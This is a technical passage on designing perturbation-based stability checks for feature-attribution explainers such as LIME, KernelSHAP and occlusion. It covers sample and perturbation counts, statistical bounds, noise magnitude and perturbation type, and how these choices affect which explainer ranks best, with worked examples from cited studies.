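Two easily confused counts determine how much computation a check takes. The perturbation count n is how many times the tester changes a feature and re-runs the explainer. The sample count m is how many samples an explainer such as LIME or KernelSHAP draws within each run. Papers on LIME often call these samples "perturbations" too, so advice to use 1,000 perturbations usually refers to m.

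A larger n makes δ a better estimate of the average change over all the noise the tester might have drawn, while a larger m makes each attribution more repeatable. Raising n cannot make up for a small m, because explainer noise inflates the absolute changes and averaging them doesn't remove the inflation. Occlusion with a fixed replacement value has no random samples, so its user only has to choose n.

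### When the check averages the changes

In the small model, occlusion's score for x1 is 3·x1. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on x1 therefore changes the score by a normal amount with a standard deviation s of 0.15. For a normal distribution, the average absolute change is s√(2/π), or about 0.80s, and the variance of the absolute change is s²(1 − 2/π), or about 0.36s². The standard deviation divided by the average is √(π/2 − 1) = √0.571, so a single draw typically misses the long-run average by about 76%. Averaging n independent draws divides this error by √n:

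Relative standard error of δ = √(0.571 / n)

The long-run δ for x1 is 0.12. The last column below shows the range within one standard error of it.

| n | Relative standard error | Typical range of δ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| 30 | 14% | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 58 | 9.9% | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| 229 | 5% | 0.114 to 0.126 |

The error falls below 10% once n reaches 58. Comparing two features takes more draws because both deviations are uncertain. If the long-run deviations differ by 20%, the tester needs about 134 draws per feature before the difference reaches two standard errors. Using the same random draws for both features can greatly reduce this number. In the small model, the deviation of x1 is then exactly three times that of x2 at any n, because the two scores change in proportion to each other under the same noise. The saving is smaller when the scores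 respond differently.

The formula also depends on scores changing smoothly. With decision trees, occlusion scores often stay constant and then jump when a feature crosses a split point. Suppose a score stays the same on 90% of draws and changes by 1 on the other 10%. The long-run δ is 0.1, but the standard deviation is 0.3, so a relative error of 10% takes 900 draws. With only three draws, there is a 73% chance that none includes the jump, which gives an estimated δ of 0. Otherwise the estimate is at least 0.33, more than three times the long-run value.

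### When each run passes or fails

Some checks have only two outcomes per perturbed input, such as whether the top three features stay the same. The tester then wants to know the failure rate, which is the share of perturbations that change the top three. A bound in Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, applies to any test of this kind with independent draws. With probability at least 1 − α, the observed rate is within ε of the true one if

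n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For a margin of ±0.1 at 95% confidence, this gives ln(40) / 0.02 = 184.4, or 185 runs. Halving the margin to ±0.05 takes 738 runs, while keeping it at ±0.1 and raising the confidence to 99% takes only 265. The bound is conservative because it holds for every possible failure rate. The usual normal approximation gives about 97 runs when the true rate is 50%, and about 35 when it is 10%.

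Showing that failures are uncommon takes fewer runs than measuring how common they are. If an explanation fails on a share p of perturbations, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate above ε with confidence 1 − α, the tester needs n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − ε) runs without a failure. At 95% confidence, this means 29 runs to rule out a failure rate above 10%, 59 for 5%, and 299 for 1%.

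| True failure rate | Passes 3 runs | Passes 10 runs | Passes 29 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 23% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 34% | 2.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |

An explanation that fails on 30% of perturbations therefore passes three runs about a third of the time. A tester can allow one failure by using 46 runs, but must decide this in advance. Starting with 29 runs and extending to 46 only after a failure raises the chance of passing an explanation with a 10% failure rate from about 5% to 7%. Testing features separately also adds chances to be wrong, so with ten features, keeping the overall error at 5% takes 51 clean runs per feature instead of 29.

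Jin and colleagues derived these bounds for a different property, which they call soft stability. They take the top quarter of features as the explanation, hide the rest, then restore up to r hidden features at random. The stability rate is the share of these additions that leave the model's prediction unchanged. They never re-run the explainer, so this is an output test. In one example, the patches that LIME selected were enough for a model to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but with three more patches it predicted "coral reef".

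Jin and colleagues used 150 samples to estimate each stability rate, which gives a margin of ±0.1 at 90% confidence. On 2,000 photographs divided into 196 patches each, the features selected by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those selected by gradient-based explainers, and all of them beat random selection. On short texts classified by the language model RoBERTa, the explainers' stability rates were hard to distinguish. Jin and colleagues caution that their guarantees are statistical and do not cover deliberate attacks. A forward perturbation check with 29 clean runs has the same limitation, because an attacker can search for the rare input that random noise would almost never produce.

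How often the top features change depends partly on how close their scores are. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, count how many repeated runs on an unchanged input return the same top features. They prove that if two features' scores vary independently, and the sum of their variances is at most ε times the squared gap between their averages, then the feature with the higher average scores higher in at least 1 − ε of runs. With standard deviations of 0.05 and a gap of 0.5, this guarantees the order in at least 98% of runs. With a gap of 0.1, the guarantee falls to 50%. More runs give a more precise estimate of how often two such close features switch order, but don't make them switch less often, so it may be better to report them as tied.

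### When the check reports the largest change

Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz ratio describe the worst case near an input. Random draws give only a lower bound on each, which can only rise as n increases. For example, if the noise on x1 is uniform within a radius r, the largest possible change in its score is 3r. The largest change among n draws averages n/(n + 1) of that, which is 75% at n = 3 and 99.5% at n = 200.

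The bound can be much looser when many features change at once. Suppose a model multiplies x1 by the sum of 100 other features. With x1 fixed at 1, occlusion's score for x1 changes by the sum of the changes in those 100 features. In the worst case, all 100 move by r in the same direction, and the score changes by 100r. Perturbations that draw each feature's change independently and uniformly almost never come close to this. The largest score change among 200 such perturbations is typically about 17r.

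Normal noise is unbounded, so the maximum tends to keep growing as perturbations are added. If the changes are normally distributed, the largest of 10 is typically about 1.8 standard deviations and the largest of 200 about 2.9. Captum uses 10 samples by default and Quantus uses 200, so the same explainer under the same noise would look about 60% less stable at the Quantus setting.

Maximums are therefore comparable only when testers use the same n and the same kind of noise. With the same kind of noise, percentiles can be compared across different n, because their long-run value does not depend on n. The 29-run rule gives 95% confidence that at most 10% of all perturbations would produce a bigger change than the largest of 29 random ones.

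### The test that varied n

Tan and colleagues tested several values of n for Reproduce-by-Poking on the tabular data, using one neural network with two hidden layers. The Inversion Score stayed nearly flat for all the explainers, though it fluctuated slightly for Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They concluded that the method is robust to the choice of n.

The result could mean that the default of three runs is enough, or that the adjustment is too small for errors in δ to make a visible difference. In the small model with n = 3, δ for x1 ranges from about 0.07 to 0.17 within one standard error. With λ = 0.1, the adjusted score then ranges from 2.98 to 2.95, a difference of about 1%. A graph of the Inversion Score would look flat even if δ were poorly measured.

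The second reading is hard to reconcile with the main results for the same network, where Reproduce-by-Poking lowered the Inversion Score by 7 to 9 points, depending on the explainer. A drop that large would require very large deviations. With δ = 37, an error of 44% would put the divisor anywhere between 3.1 and 6.3, which would greatly affect a single attribution. But the Inversion Score averages over many test inputs, so individual errors can partly cancel.

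Three runs may therefore be enough for an average over a dataset, but the test does not show that they are enough for one explanation. To find out, Tan and colleagues could compare individual adjusted attributions at n = 3 with those at, say, n = 58. Plotting the unadjusted Inversion Score on the same graph would also show how large an effect the adjustment has.

### How many samples the explainer needs

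The right m varies widely between inputs. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows a case from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, where LIME gave contradictory scores with 100 and 2,000 samples. The paper's version of LIME, BayesLIME, adds an interval around each score. The intervals overlapped at 100 samples, so the most important feature was unclear, but at 2,000 samples one feature stood out.

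They also derived a formula, called perturbations-to-go, for the number of extra samples an explanation needs. The user first draws a small number S of samples and fits the linear model. The number still to draw is

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/z)²) − S

Here s² is the average squared error of the linear fit, with nearby samples weighted more heavily, and π̄ is the average weight. W is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Slack and colleagues describe W as the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width.

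Suppose the first 200 samples give s² = 0.02 and π̄ = 0.5, and the user wants each score to within ±0.02. The formula gives a total of about 1,537 samples, so the user needs about 1,337 more. A margin of ±0.01 would take four times as many samples in total, about 6,147.

Slack and colleagues tested the formula on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4. They started with 200 samples, then drew the number the formula gave, and the resulting intervals closely matched the requested widths. At the stricter settings, the formula gave between 200 and 20,000 samples depending on the image, so any single default would be larger than necessary for some images and far too small for others.

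In a separate test, the 95% intervals from 100 samples contained the same explainer's 10,000-sample score between 91% and 97% of the time for BayesLIME, and between 88% and 98% for the equivalent version of SHAP. The intervals therefore measure how far a score is from the one that more sampling would give. If a linear function fits the model poorly, more samples make the scores more precise but don't improve the fit.

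Someone who needs only the top features may only need to settle their order. LIME often selects features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with the part of the output that the features already chosen don't explain. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) tests at each step whether the best candidate would still beat the runner-up in a fresh set of samples. Its lead must exceed Zα·√(2V/m), where V is the estimated variance of the difference between the two candidates, m is the number of samples, and Zα is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 allows for random variation in both the current samples and the fresh ones.

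If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates a new sample size, m′ = m·(Zα/Zp)², where Zp is the current lead's value on the same scale as Zα. With 1,000 samples and Zp = 0.8, the new size is about 4,228. It then draws more samples and starts again. Two equally important features would keep it running indefinitely, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum sample size.

Over 20 runs of each method on a random forest that classifies breast tumours, S-LIME selected features more consistently than LIME with 1,000 samples. Agreement was measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index for the single top feature was 0.61 for LIME and 1.0 for S-LIME. For the top five features, it was 0.59 for LIME and 0.85 for S-LIME. On a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, S-LIME raised the index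 for the top feature from 0.37 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.31 to 1.0 for another. However, S-LIME could draw up to 10,000 samples in the tumour experiment and 100,000 in the sepsis experiment. The results therefore show that LIME needed more than 1,000 samples, but not how the two methods would compare with the same number of samples.

KernelSHAP has similar difficulties with rankings. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tests how many of the top ranks in an attribution are statistically significant. On credit data, with a 5% error rate, the tests failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. A check that counts changes in rank on such inputs would record many failures that the perturbations did not cause.

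*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) introduces EAGLE, which tries to learn more from each sample by selecting samples that are close to the input and in directions where the linear fit is still uncertain. Over six datasets, EAGLE needed 310 to 390 samples to determine the coefficients as tightly as BayesLIME did with 500, and only 60 to 240 to match BayesLIME's consistency between runs. With 500 samples, its average Jaccard index for the top five features was between 0.78 and 0.86 on every dataset, compared with 0.65 to 0.77 for LIME.

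EAGLE's sample selection takes time, though. On the COMPAS data, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds to produce an explanation from 500 samples, and LIME took 0.11 seconds. LIME could draw tens of thousands of samples in 8.2 seconds, so EAGLE is worthwhile mainly when each model call is slow or expensive.

Chugh and colleagues also prove that the number of samples needed grows with the square of the accuracy, so halving the error takes four times as many samples, but only logarithmically with the confidence level. Their bound grows at least with the square of the number of features d, although they describe this growth as linear. It would be linear if the samples covered every direction at a rate κ that stayed constant as d grew, but their analysis limits each sample vector to a length of 1, so κ cannot exceed 1/d.

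A tester can also repeat the explainer on the unchanged input to see how much its scores vary. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) runs the explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs in its main experiments and measures how much the score distributions of different features overlap. Using fewer runs changed the results little for LIME and SHAP, except on a dataset of mobile phones, where five runs made the features look more clearly separated than they were. This is probably because averages of only five runs scatter more, which can exaggerate the gaps between features. These runs measure only explainer noise, so the result does not mean that five perturbed inputs are enough for a check.

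### When to stop and how to divide a budget

Stopping when the running average seems to have settled can fail. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), an audit of repeated outputs from language models, describes a rule that counted the average as settled once it came within a tolerance of the average over all runs. The last run always meets this condition because the two averages are then identical, and 48 of 98 cases met it only there. The tolerance of 0.05 was also ambiguous: 50 cases settled before the last run if it was an absolute amount, and 80 if it was a fraction of the average.

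A better approach is to fix the required precision first:

1. Choose the smallest change in a score that would matter, and set m so that the explainer's margin of error is well below it. For a change of 0.1, a margin of ±0.02 is reasonable.
2. For a pass-or-fail criterion, stop at the first failure or after 29 passes. An explanation that fails on 30% of perturbations will on average take only 3.3 runs to fail.
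3. For an average, start with 29 draws, which are 95% likely to include any jump that occurs on at least 10% of perturbations. Divide the standard deviation of the absolute changes by their average, then divide the result by the relative error that is acceptable. The square of this number is the total n. If the standard deviation is 0.09, the average is 0.12 and the acceptable error is 10%, n is 57.

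A tester who only wants to know whether δ is below a limit can stop early if the answer is clear. Looking at the results repeatedly makes a wrong answer more likely, so it helps to plan the looks in advance, for example at 15, 30 and 60 draws, and to widen the interval from 1.96 to 2.39 standard errors to allow for three looks. With a limit of 0.2 and an estimated δ of 0.12, the interval after 15 draws would extend to about 0.18, so the tester could stop there.

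The best way to divide a fixed budget depends on whether the tester is judging one explanation or an explainer's average stability over many inputs. For an average, more inputs are usually worth more than more repeats. Let B be the variance of the true deviation between inputs and A the average variance of a single absolute change within an input. With K inputs and n perturbations each, the variance of the overall average is (B + A/n)/K. If each input costs 1 + n explanations, this is smallest when

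n = √(A/B)

If the true deviations vary between inputs by 25% of their average and the noise is normal, the best n is about 3, which is also the default in Reproduce-by-Poking. With a budget of 400 explanations, the tester could check 100 inputs at n = 3 and estimate the average deviation with a relative error of about 5%. At n = 58, the same budget covers only six inputs, and the error rises to about 11%. The best n is even smaller if the deviations vary more between inputs, or if the tester checks several features separately against the same original explanation.

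For a single explanation, checking other inputs does not help, so the whole budget should go to n and m. Checking six features at n = 58 takes 349 explanations. With 1,537 samples each, that is about 536,000 model calls, or nine minutes at 1,000 calls per second. The earlier example, with n = 3 and 1,000 samples, would take 19 seconds, but each deviation would typically be off by 44%.

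## Choosing the noise magnitude

The noise magnitude σ determines how far from the original input the tester checks for changes in the attribution. If σ is too small, the perturbed inputs stay too close to the original for the attribution to change, or the changes are too small to distinguish from explainer noise. If σ is too large, the prediction changes, or the perturbed inputs no longer resemble the training data and the model's behaviour on them is a poor guide to the original prediction.

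### A neuron with a kink

A model with one artificial neuron, max(0, x − 1), illustrates the problem with small noise. Its output is 0 up to x = 1 and then rises one for one with x, so its gradient is 0 below x = 1 and 1 above it. If the attribution is the gradient, it is 0 at x = 0.9, and a perturbation changes it only by adding more than 0.1 to x.

| σ | Draws that cross the kink | Chance that 3 draws include a crossing | Draws needed for a 95% chance of a crossing |
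|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Almost none | Almost none | Out of reach |
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 131 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 40% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 67% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 81% | 6 |

Each crossing changes the attribution by 1, so over many draws δ approaches the fraction of draws that cross. At σ = 0.05 that fraction is 0.023, but with only three draws, δ is 0 in 93% of cases.

Raising σ to 0.1 reduces the draws needed from 131 to 18, but the check then tests the effect of larger perturbations. If x is a measurement with a typical error of 0.05, the tester wants to know what happens at 0.05, and so needs more draws, not a larger σ. It makes sense to choose σ first, based on the size of the perturbations of interest, and then choose an n large enough to catch a change that is rare at that σ.

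Published settings often differ by more than this. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a variance-based explainer, used noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the local Lipschitz ratio and a bound of 0.02 for max-sensitivity, with ten samples for each. On the neuron, noise of 0.2 would cross the kink on 31% of draws, while noise bounded by 0.02 could never reach it. The two metrics therefore test the same explainer over neighbourhoods of different sizes.

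With a random explainer, small noise can also change the score too little to distinguish from the variation between runs. Suppose repeated runs on an unchanged input give scores with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.028. In the three-feature model, noise of 0.001 on x1 changes its correct score by about 0.003, a tenth of that. The tester would get almost the same δ without changing the input. Noise of 0.05 changes the score by about 0.15, which is easy to distinguish from the variation between runs.

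### Draws that change the label

Discarding the draws that change the prediction makes the remaining ones unrepresentative, more so as σ grows. Suppose a classifier uses the neuron and predicts class 1 when the output exceeds 0.05, so the class changes at x = 1.05. All draws above 1 cross the kink at x = 1, but the tester discards those above 1.05 because they change the class.

| σ | Draws kept | δ from all draws | δ from the draws kept |
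|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.42 | 0.06 |

As σ increases from 0.2 to 0.5, the explanation looks more stable because the tester discards nearly all the draws that changed it. A tester who kept only draws with exactly the same output would discard every crossing and find a δ of 0 at any σ.

Every δ should therefore be reported with its acceptance rate, the share of draws accepted. This rate cannot always be calculated from published figures. Tolay kept at most five of the ten draws for each record, so the 480 perturbed inputs kept for the decision tree are consistent with any acceptance rate from 48% to about 96%.

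The acceptance rate can be high even when the noise is large. *APEX* (2026), which probes neural networks by adding noise to their internal activations, also tested noise on the inputs. At very large magnitudes, the output no longer depended on the input, and the predictions tended to collapse onto one dominant class. An input already in that class would keep its label no matter how much noise the tester added.

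### What to measure the noise in

Reproduce-by-Poking scales the noise to each feature's current value. This is simple, but the amount of noise then depends on where the scale's zero is. Five per cent of 20 °C is 1 degree, while 5% of the same temperature in kelvin is about 15 degrees, and at 0 °C the rule adds no noise. The table compares this rule with three others for a set of temperatures with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, an interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of 11 degrees and a thermometer that is typically off by 0.5 degrees.

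| Rule | Noise at 20 °C | Noise at the same temperature in kelvin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the value | 1 | 15 | No noise at zero |
| 5% of the standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.4 | A few extreme values inflate it |
| 5% of the interquartile range | 0.55 | 0.55 | Zero if one value dominates the data |
| Measurement error | 0.5 | 0.5 | Often unknown |

The choice of noise magnitude can decide the result. At x = 0.9, 5% noise has a standard deviation of 0.045, and 1.3% of draws cross the neuron's kink. If someone stores the feature as u = x − 1 and rewrites the model as max(0, u), the same input becomes −0.1 and the standard deviation falls to 0.005. The kink is then 20 standard deviations away, so the explanation looks perfectly stable, even though the model computes the same function.

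Percentages work especially badly for standardised features, which have a mean of zero. In Tan and colleagues' tabular data, the feature they later planted followed a standard normal distribution during training. About 8% of such values lie within 0.1 of zero, where 5% noise is less than 0.005 standard deviations.

*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) also scales the noise to the feature's value, except at zero, where scaled noise would be zero. At noise level ε, a feature with value v gets noise of ε·|v|, or ε if v is zero. With ε = 0.05, a value of 0.001 gets noise of 0.00005, while a value of 0 gets 0.05, a thousand times as much. For an income in dollars, though, the noise at zero is only five cents.

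They justify the noise by the errors found in business data, which is a sound way to choose it, but not all their examples fit noise set as a percentage of the feature's value. A reported income may be off by a few per cent because of rounding, an error that does grow with the income. But a count of credit inquiries may lag by one, and an employee's tenure may be off by a few months, however large the count or long the tenure. A fixed error of one inquiry or three months would suit those features better than a percentage.

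Sengupta and colleagues point to sensor noise and the rounding of digital signals, and add noise of the same size to every feature. This is reasonable for pixels, which share a scale. If the features are age in years and income in dollars, the same noise would be far too large for age or far too small for income, unless the tester standardises them first.

When the measurement error is unknown, Tolay's August 2026 study of attack detection is a good example of a documented protocol. Tolay added noise to each feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 times the feature's interquartile range in the validation data. The protocol also kept perturbed values nonnegative and between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, and limited how far the prediction could change.

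For a normally distributed feature, 0.01 of the interquartile range is about 1.3% of the standard deviation. The rule would have failed for the feature Number, which Tolay did not perturb. Number has the same value in about 89% of the test records, so its interquartile range is zero. The same noise scale can also affect records very differently. With the decision tree, it changed the size of the attribution scores by an average of 28% for attack records and 5% for benign ones.

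When the tester perturbs many features at once, the total noise also matters, because the combined length of independent changes grows with the square root of their number. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) gives an extreme example from language models, which represent each token as a list of thousands of numbers called an embedding. In Llama-3-8B, adding noise of 0.1 to each number made the combined noise more than 14 times as long as the embedding. For the combined noise to be 5% of the embedding's length, the noise on each number could be only about 0.00035.

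### Correlated features and realistic inputs

Even a small change to one feature alone can produce an input that could not exist. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 to the difference. That is 32% of the difference's usual spread, about three times the 10% the tester intended for each feature.

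Tolay's features include the smallest, largest and average packet size. In a flow of identical packets, the three are equal, and adding independent noise to each will usually push the average above the maximum or below the minimum. Tolay acknowledges that the perturbations do not generate realistic traffic.

One remedy is to draw the noise with the same correlations as the data. For images, where the relationships are more complicated, a generative model can produce the variations. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) replaces LIME's usual perturbations with images from such a model. Its fastest version uses a normalising flow, a network that converts an image into a list of random-looking numbers and can convert the list back exactly. It mixes the original image's list with a random one, in a proportion that averages one half, and converts the result into a new image. Because the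 whole image changes, features that belong together, such as separate areas of hair, change together.

They measured how far such images lie from the training data of a classifier that recognises hair colour in celebrity portraits. A higher score means the classifier's internal representation of an image is less typical.

| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| Portraits altered by the normalising flow | 398 |
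| Unaltered portraits | 413 |
| Portraits altered by a diffusion model | 415 |
| Portraits with blurred patches | 496 |
| Photographs from an unrelated dataset | 640 |
| Portraits with blacked-out patches | 717 |
| Pure random noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, a portrait with black patches is less like the training data than a photograph of a different subject. The black patches also made the classifier more likely to predict black hair, so the explainer was partly measuring the effect of their colour.

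To use a sampler like this in a forward perturbation check, the mixing proportion would have to be much lower than one half, because the check needs samples that keep the original prediction, while LIME benefits from samples that fall into other classes. The tester could measure only the change in the whole attribution, because no feature changes alone. Training the sampler also requires the model's training data or something similar. Ademi and colleagues chose their settings by inspecting the resulting images because an extensive search was impractical. Sampling time is less of an obstacle, since 1,000 samples took about 5 seconds with the flow and 35 seconds with the diffusion model, compared with about 2 seconds for LIME's own perturbations.

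### Categories and text

Noise of 5% has no meaning for a categorical feature such as "married". Adding 0.05 to the column that encodes it changes a 1 to 1.05, a value that no training record contains. Tolay and Văduva and colleagues leave categorical features unchanged, so their results cover only changes to numerical features.

A better option for a feature with few categories is to try every alternative. If an applicant's employment type has five possible values, the tester computes four more explanations, one for each other value. The tester can then weight each explanation by how common that category is among otherwise similar applicants. This result is kept separate from the results for numeric features, because changing employment type is not a small change and averaging it with 5% noise on income would hide both effects.

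Words raise the same difficulty, and explainers for text usually hide them instead. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* compares five ways of doing so:

- deleting the word
- putting a special mask token in its place
- replacing its embedding with zeros
- blocking the model's attention to it, which leaves the positions of the other words unchanged
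- averaging the predictions over ten replacements suggested by a language model, which is more than ten times slower than the other methods

Most of these produce texts unlike any in ordinary training data. The paper addresses this by including texts with hidden words in training, which lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. Only someone who can retrain the model can do this, and the explanations then describe the retrained model, not the original.

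Hiding a word is too drastic for a forward perturbation check, because the word has to remain in the text to receive a new score. Replacing it with a synonym avoids this problem. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) measures the amount of change as the share of words replaced (the perturbation rate) and uses a genetic algorithm to search for the smallest set of replacements that destabilises an explanation. In one example, the word "tennis" ranked seventh in the original explanation, with a weight of 0.04. Two altered versions of the text, with very different perturbation rates, both moved it to first place with a weight above 3. Their explanations were 26.5% and 28.9% similar to the original, so the perturbation rate was a poor guide to how much the explanation changed.

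Distance in meaning may be a better scale. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) hides words or sentences and measures how far the embeddings of the remaining text are from those of the original. It gives more weight to closer texts and sets the scale to the median of these distances. This adapts to each text, but half of the perturbed texts always count as close, even if all of them are very different from the original, so a check that compares several texts needs a fixed limit. The tester also has to match features by position, or every synonym substitution will count as one word leaving the explanation and another entering it.

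### What two noise sweeps found

Tolay also ran the stability analysis at half and twice the main noise level. The table gives the average overlap of the top five features (Jaccard index) and the average relative change in the size of the scores.

| Noise (multiple of the interquartile range) | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.913 and 12% | 0.912 and 6% | 0.818 and 17% |
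| 0.01 | 0.866 and 16% | 0.885 and 10% | 0.783 and 19% |
| 0.02 | 0.822 and 20% | 0.859 and 13% | 0.749 and 22% |

More noise made every model's explanations less stable by both measures. The decision tree and the random forest tied on overlap at the lowest noise level, but the forest was clearly ahead at the highest, so testing only one level could have produced either result. The choice of summary also matters, because XGBoost's average overlap fell steadily while its median was 0.667 at all three levels. The median stayed the same because the overlap of two lists of five features can take only six values.

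The sweep also starts too high to show where the changes begin. TreeSHAP always gives the same scores for the same input, so the change would be zero without any perturbation. But at 0.005, XGBoost's change is already more than three quarters of its change at 0.02. Some of the change at 0.005 may come from the percentile limits, since a record that starts outside them moves to the limit however small the noise is. Testing levels of 0.001 and below would help separate the effect of the limits from that of the noise.

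Tan and colleagues varied the noise for Reproduce-by-Poking from 1% to 9% of each feature's value, using the same data and neural network as in their test of n. The Inversion Score varied only slightly, so they concluded that the method is not overly sensitive to the noise magnitude. They plotted the Inversion Score rather than δ, so the graph does not show how much the attributions changed.

As in the test of n, the curve would be flat if the adjustment had little effect. In the three-feature model, the adjusted score for x1 is 2.99 at 1% noise and 2.94 at 9%. But if the adjustment produced the improvement in the main results, the curve should slope. With SHAP on this network, faithfulness rose from 64.8% to 74.7% at 5% noise. If faithfulness is an average of effects between 0 and 1, weighted by the scores, this rise requires the features' divisors to differ by a factor of at least 1.6.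 If scores change in proportion to the noise, that minimum would be about 1.1 at 1% noise and 2.1 at 9%. The Inversion Score would then vary more than slightly over the range tested, falling from about 24% to 15%.

Explainer noise could flatten the curve, because it contributes the same amount to δ at every magnitude. This might apply to SHAP and LIME, but not to occlusion with a fixed replacement value.

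A flat curve also doesn't show that the noise was reasonable. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, the performance of a method for detecting language models' errors varied by less than 2% as the noise on each number in the embedding rose from 0.001 to 1. Over that range, the combined noise went from about a seventh of the embedding's length to about 140 times its length.

### When the perturbation decides the winner

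The kind of perturbation can matter as much as its size, as Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They tested attributions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by replacing pixels in order of attribution score and measuring the area under the curve of the model's output. A lower area is better, because the output should fall quickly when the most important pixels are replaced first.

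They compared KernelSHAP with two explainers that use the network's internals. Saliency scores each pixel by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer.

| Explainer | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
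| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

With the same model and explanations, Saliency scores best under uniform noise and LRP scores best under blurring, both of which are common choices. On chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three explainers score best by choosing among three kinds of perturbation, three numbers of pixels per step, and whether to normalise the scores. On ImageNet photographs, Saliency scored best even under the settings chosen to favour LRP or KernelSHAP, but its lead could shrink to less than 1%.

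The Mean Resilience Rank avoids relying on one combination of settings by averaging each explainer's rank over all of them. With three explainers, the best in each combination gets 0, the next 1/3 and the worst 2/3. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is much smaller than their standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31.

Using an average rank across settings makes it harder to pick a convenient one, but the researcher still chooses which settings to include. The average rank also takes more computation and can change when someone adds another explainer to the comparison. Wickstrøm and colleagues tested it only on output tests. They left robustness measures, which depend on noise settings in the same way, to future work.

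*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that even for a linear model, the best-scoring attribution method depends on how features are perturbed. Replacing features with zero gives the best score to occlusion and Integrated Gradients, among others, while adding uniform noise gives it to Saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. In the three-feature model at (1, 5, 1), setting x2 to zero lowers the output by 5, while setting x1 to zero lowers it by only 3. But changing x1 by a given amount affects the output three times as much as changing x2 by the same amount. Replacing features with zero rewards occlusion, which measures the first kind of effect, and adding uniform noise rewards the gradient, which measures the second.

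They also compared more than 15 explainers on photographs, using a range of replacement rules. The rankings varied widely when the test removed the most important pixels first, and much less when it started from an empty image and restored them. The smaller variation in the second test is not very reassuring, because 80% of that score came from images far from the training data. Explainers did well if they quickly brought the image back to something the model could recognise. Averaging ranks over many settings would not correct this fault, because all the settings share it.

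In other recent work, Ademi and colleagues similarly found that each way of perturbing images for LIME did best when the test replaced pixels in the same way. Some researchers now account for this. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates explainers under two kinds of perturbation and measures how far the scores differ. Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat such scores as dependent on the protocol and as only part of the evidence.

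In a forward perturbation check, changing only the noise magnitude can reverse the ranking of two attribution methods. An example is the gradient and occlusion with a replacement value of zero, both applied to the model x + max(0, x − 1) at x = 0.9. The gradient stays at 1 unless the noise pushes x above 1, where it jumps to 2, while occlusion's score changes slightly with every draw.

| σ | δ for the gradient | δ for occlusion | More stable |
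|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | Gradient |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Gradient |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Occlusion |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.20 | Occlusion |

### Sweeping the magnitude

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, describes a way to choose an explainer's settings, which is to vary a setting gradually and look for a region where the explanations stop changing. This suits the explainer's sample count m. For the noise magnitude it would be circular, because the tester would be selecting the range in which the explanation looks stable. Văduva and colleagues instead repeated their comparison of tree-based models at four noise levels and found that the ranking stayed consistent. A sweep of this kind can follow a plan that the tester writes down in advance:

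1. Choose a unit for each numerical feature, preferably its measurement error and otherwise its standard deviation or interquartile range. List the features that will stay fixed, and plan separate tests for categories and words.
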